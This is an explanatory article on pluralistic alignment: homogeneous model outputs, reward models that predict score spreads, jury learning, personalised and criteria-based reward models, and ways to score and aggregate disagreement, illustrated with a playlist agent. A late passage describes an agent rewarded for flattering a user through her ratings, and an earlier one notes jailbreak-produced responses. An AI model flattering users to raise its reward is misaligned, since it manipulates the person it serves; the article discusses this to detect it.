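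Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline was too weak. Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-request pairs expressing different ideas, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief, typically scored about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The effect is therefore smaller than it first appeared, but it remains.

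The time example also lacks the two main clusters that Jiang and colleagues described. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original team's answers and found a river in 90 percent and weaving in only 3 percent. The share using one metaphor is therefore even larger than the original description suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

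Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers need to change how they train models, partly because a sampling method meant to increase variety had made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by rewording the request. Telling a model it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety across all the models' answers. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. However, that share excludes answers the labelling model could not classify, which rose from 20 percent to around 40 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good.

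Much of the original evidence still holds. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the similarity measurement with 15 models, most of them newer, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They did not test the results about human ratings. Neither team knows how varied people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

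### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose proof linked reward models to the Borda count, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who is choosing. To keep some of the disagreement, they proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number.

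In a simple version, the scores for each output follow a bell curve with an average m and a standard deviation s. The chance that a random listener prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts the averages and the spreads together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

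Choices can reveal the spread because divisive and safe playlists win in different patterns. Suppose one of each has an average score of 0, but the divisive playlist has a standard deviation of 3 and the safe one 0.5. Each competes against a weak rival with an average of −1 and a strong rival with an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Playlist | Wins against the weak rival | Wins against the strong rival |
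|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 63% | 37% |
| Safe | 92% | 8% |

Both playlists win half their comparisons on average, so a standard reward model fitted to these results would give them the same score. The distributional model can distinguish them by the spread of their scores, but it can't show whether the wide spread comes from differences in taste or from error. Finding that out would require asking the same listeners again.

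Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on choices between chatbot responses. Some raters were told to prefer helpful, honest responses, and others to prefer responses that did not comply with harmful requests. The model received all the choices together, with no labels showing which instructions applied. It still identified responses on which the two goals conflicted. When the researchers penalised responses with a wide spread, the model became much less likely to prefer those produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

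That penalty makes sense when a wide spread is a sign of danger. In matters of taste, it would favour a safe playlist over one that half the guests love.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't show that listeners are split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and compares the predicted distributions with sets of human ratings for the same response. The model predicted several peaks more often when raters disagreed strongly about a response.

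A wide distribution can also mean that the model has too little information to make a prediction. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) separates this from disagreement by predicting vote counts. Five readers decided whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise. The model predicts the share of readers who will say yes and the certainty of that prediction. If an even split is certain, a 3–2 vote in either direction has a 62.5 percent chance and a unanimous vote about 6 percent. If every share is equally likely, each of these outcomes has a 33 percent chance. The expected share is one half in both cases, but a playlist agent should respond to them differently. The agent can ask the host which kind of music she wants if listeners are known to be divided, but the model's developers need more votes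 if the model is uncertain.

### Choosing a panel

A predicted distribution shows how many people will disagree, but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by training a model to predict each rater's judgments. The user decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new item and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

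Gordon and colleagues tested the system on toxic online comments and asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, as the juries implied by the original dataset. The change in jury members changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments, though the new verdicts are not necessarily better.

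The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted one rating for everyone. Some of that gain may have come from learning how severe each rater was rather than what each disliked. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each rater made a toxicity model much more accurate about individuals. Comparing the system with a model that had such corrections would be a fairer test of whether it learned individual taste. The system also predicted the average of all raters better than leading standard models did, with an error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41, so modelling individuals can help even when only the average matters.

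A radio station could use the same method to judge playlists with a panel of, say, eight regular listeners and four newcomers. But the station could choose panelists only from people who had already rated enough music, and only by characteristics recorded in the data. Characteristics such as age and gender may not predict people's preferences well, such as whether they want a quiet dinner.

### Inferring one person's taste from a few choices

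A new user has no record in the dataset, so a personal reward model has to learn her taste from a few choices. Poddar and colleagues developed variational preference learning to do this. As *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes it, an encoder turns the user's choices between pairs of outputs into a short list of numbers that represents her preferences. The reward model then uses this list to score each new output for her.

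Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes, makes the idea easier to follow. The system learns a few scores that all users share and gives each user her own weights:

personal score = w1 × shared score 1 + w2 × shared score 2 + …

It learns the shared scores and the weights together by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to choices labelled with the chooser's identity. The shared scores have no names, but suppose one measures quietness and another familiarity. Half of the hosts give quietness a weight of 3 and familiarity a weight of 1, and the other half do the reverse. A quiet list of unfamiliar songs scores 1 for quietness and 0 for familiarity, and a loud list of familiar songs scores 0 and 1.

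A host who cares more about quietness would choose the quiet list 88 percent of the time. If a new host chooses it once, the chance that she belongs to that group is 88 percent. After two such choices, it is 98 percent. The system can learn this fast because it starts with only two possible kinds of host, both of which choose fairly consistently. If each kind picked the list that suited them only 60 percent of the time, even three identical choices would leave the chance at 77 percent.

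Testing whether the user likes the system's choices is harder. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* compared its own method with variational preference learning and five other personal reward models. Each method chose one of 64 candidate texts for a user, and its score depended on how closely the wording matched a reference text. This is an imperfect test of taste, since a user might prefer a text with completely different wording.

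### Letting the user state the criteria

A system can ask users what they want instead of inferring it. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) presents a leaderboard that ranks language models by each user's criteria, such as a preference for short answers.

Jia and colleagues started with 10,794 votes between pairs of chatbot responses to subjective or creative requests. In a sample of 50 pairs, annotators considered both responses acceptable more than 92 percent of the time. For each pair, they had GPT-4o write criteria that could explain a preference for either response. They used these criteria to train a reward model that receives a request, two responses and some criteria, and predicts which response fits the criteria better.

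The table shows accuracy on topics left out of the training data. When the criteria supported the response that had lost the original vote, the model had to choose against the usual preference.

| Model | Criteria support the original winner | Criteria support the original loser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Jia and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model | 97.0% | 97.5% |

The same criteria also changed the ranking of 12 language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked last for detailed analysis and first for concise writing, while DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.83, where −1 is a complete reversal.

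These results show that the model can apply a stated criterion, but not that users would agree with its choices. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so each one matched a difference between them. A real host might ask for "something warm", which could describe either of two playlists. She might also say she wants unfamiliar music and then enjoy the familiar songs more. To test for agreement, researchers would need to ask users for their criteria in advance and compare the model's choices with what those users later preferred.

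Accuracy also fell when the model scored each response separately instead of comparing two. Across five versions of the test on new topics, accuracy averaged 71.1 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for the full method. This matters because most methods of training with a reward model need a score for a single output.

Jia and colleagues found that the criteria for winning responses did not form a separate group from the criteria for losing ones, and they conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective requests. But voters must have some taste in common, because existing reward models predicted between 60.0 and 68.7 percent of the original votes without any criteria, and guessing would be right half the time.

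### Scoring predictions of disagreement

Accuracy against majority votes gives no credit for predicting how opinion will divide. A better measure is cross-entropy, the same penalty that developers use to train reward models. If a share q of people choose A and the model predicts a share p, the penalty is

−q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Suppose one model predicts three vote shares exactly, while a second predicts 90 percent for A every time.

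| Actual share for A | First model's penalty | Second model's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Both models correctly predict that A wins the last two votes, so accuracy would not separate them. Cross-entropy penalises the second model for its false confidence. Even perfect predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.56, so an evaluator should report how far each model's score is above that minimum.

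Small panels distort this lowest value, just as they distort the accuracy ceiling. If the true split is 60–40, the lowest value is 0.67, but estimates from three votes per pair would average 0.46. With 25 votes per pair, as in Infinity-Chat, they would average about 0.65. Cross-entropy still ranks models fairly with few voters, because predicting the true share gives the lowest average penalty over many pairs.

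Developers can also use vote shares in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes a standard reward model trained on the shares, another trained only on majority verdicts, and models that predict both an average and a spread for each response.

To test a personal reward model, evaluators need to know who chose what, which vote shares don't show. They can divide each person's choices into two groups, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does. The model infers the person's taste from one group, and evaluators check its predictions against the other.

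*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares how well each user's held-out choices are predicted by preferences fitted to that user, to the whole population, and to another user picked at random. Beating the random user's preferences is the easier test. Suppose a user's own fitted preferences predict 68 percent of her choices correctly, another user's predict 62 percent, and the population's predict 70 percent. Her fitted preferences have captured something about her, but the population's still predict her choices better.

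Methods that use written profiles need a similar control. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains the same kind of reward model with and without a summary of the user's past conversations, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the summary.

### Few choices, noise and flattery

Most users will make only a few comparisons for each kind of task. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* could test personal reward models on only one of its groups of tasks, because users in the other groups had no recorded choices between outputs. With so little data, random choices can easily look like taste. If 1,000 people with no preference between jazz and folk each chose ten times at random, about 109 of them would choose the same style at least eight times. A personal model trained on those people's choices might predict a strong preference for that style, but it would be right only half the time on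 new choices.

To get more from each user's choices, *PerSPL* (2026) trains a personal reward model on them, uses it to label a shared pool of responses the user has not judged, and then trains on both sets of labels. But scores for different requests are not directly comparable. A model that scores two playlists 8 and 6 for a dinner, and two others 2 and 0 for a road trip, predicts an 88 percent preference in both cases. A rule that labelled everything above 5 as good would accept both dinner playlists and reject both road-trip ones. *PerSPL* makes the scores more comparable by subtracting each pair's average, which turns both pairs into 1 and −1. The method still depends on the first model being roughly right, because training on its mistakes could reinforce them.

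Even accurate personal scores could narrow what a user hears. If a host chooses quiet jazz twice and the agent offers only quiet jazz from then on, her later choices can't show that she would also have enjoyed folk. The model would seem more and more accurate while learning less about her. The agent could reduce this risk by including a few unfamiliar kinds of music and recording how she reacts.

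A personal reward model could also learn that a user likes flattery. If the host gives higher ratings to playlists whose descriptions praise her taste, an agent trained on her ratings is rewarded for writing more praise, which is a personal form of reward exploitation. Hiding some of the descriptions when she rates the playlists would show whether the praise raises her ratings.

### One playlist for twelve guests

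Even if a model perfectly predicts how each guest would rate a playlist, the host still has to decide how to weigh those ratings when choosing one playlist for the group. Suppose eight of twelve guests would rate playlist A 9 out of 10 and the other four would rate it 1, while all twelve would rate playlist B 6. A has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but a host who wants no guest to be miserable should play B.

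The make-up of a jury involves the same choice. If a jury reflects the guest list, with eight seats for people who love A and four for people who hate it, A has the higher average. If the host gives each group six seats, A's average falls to 5 and B wins. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, moving one seat from the larger group to the smaller one would be enough, because A's average would fall to about 5.7. The host can then see how much the verdict depends on her choice of jury, but she still has to decide whose enjoyment counts and how much.
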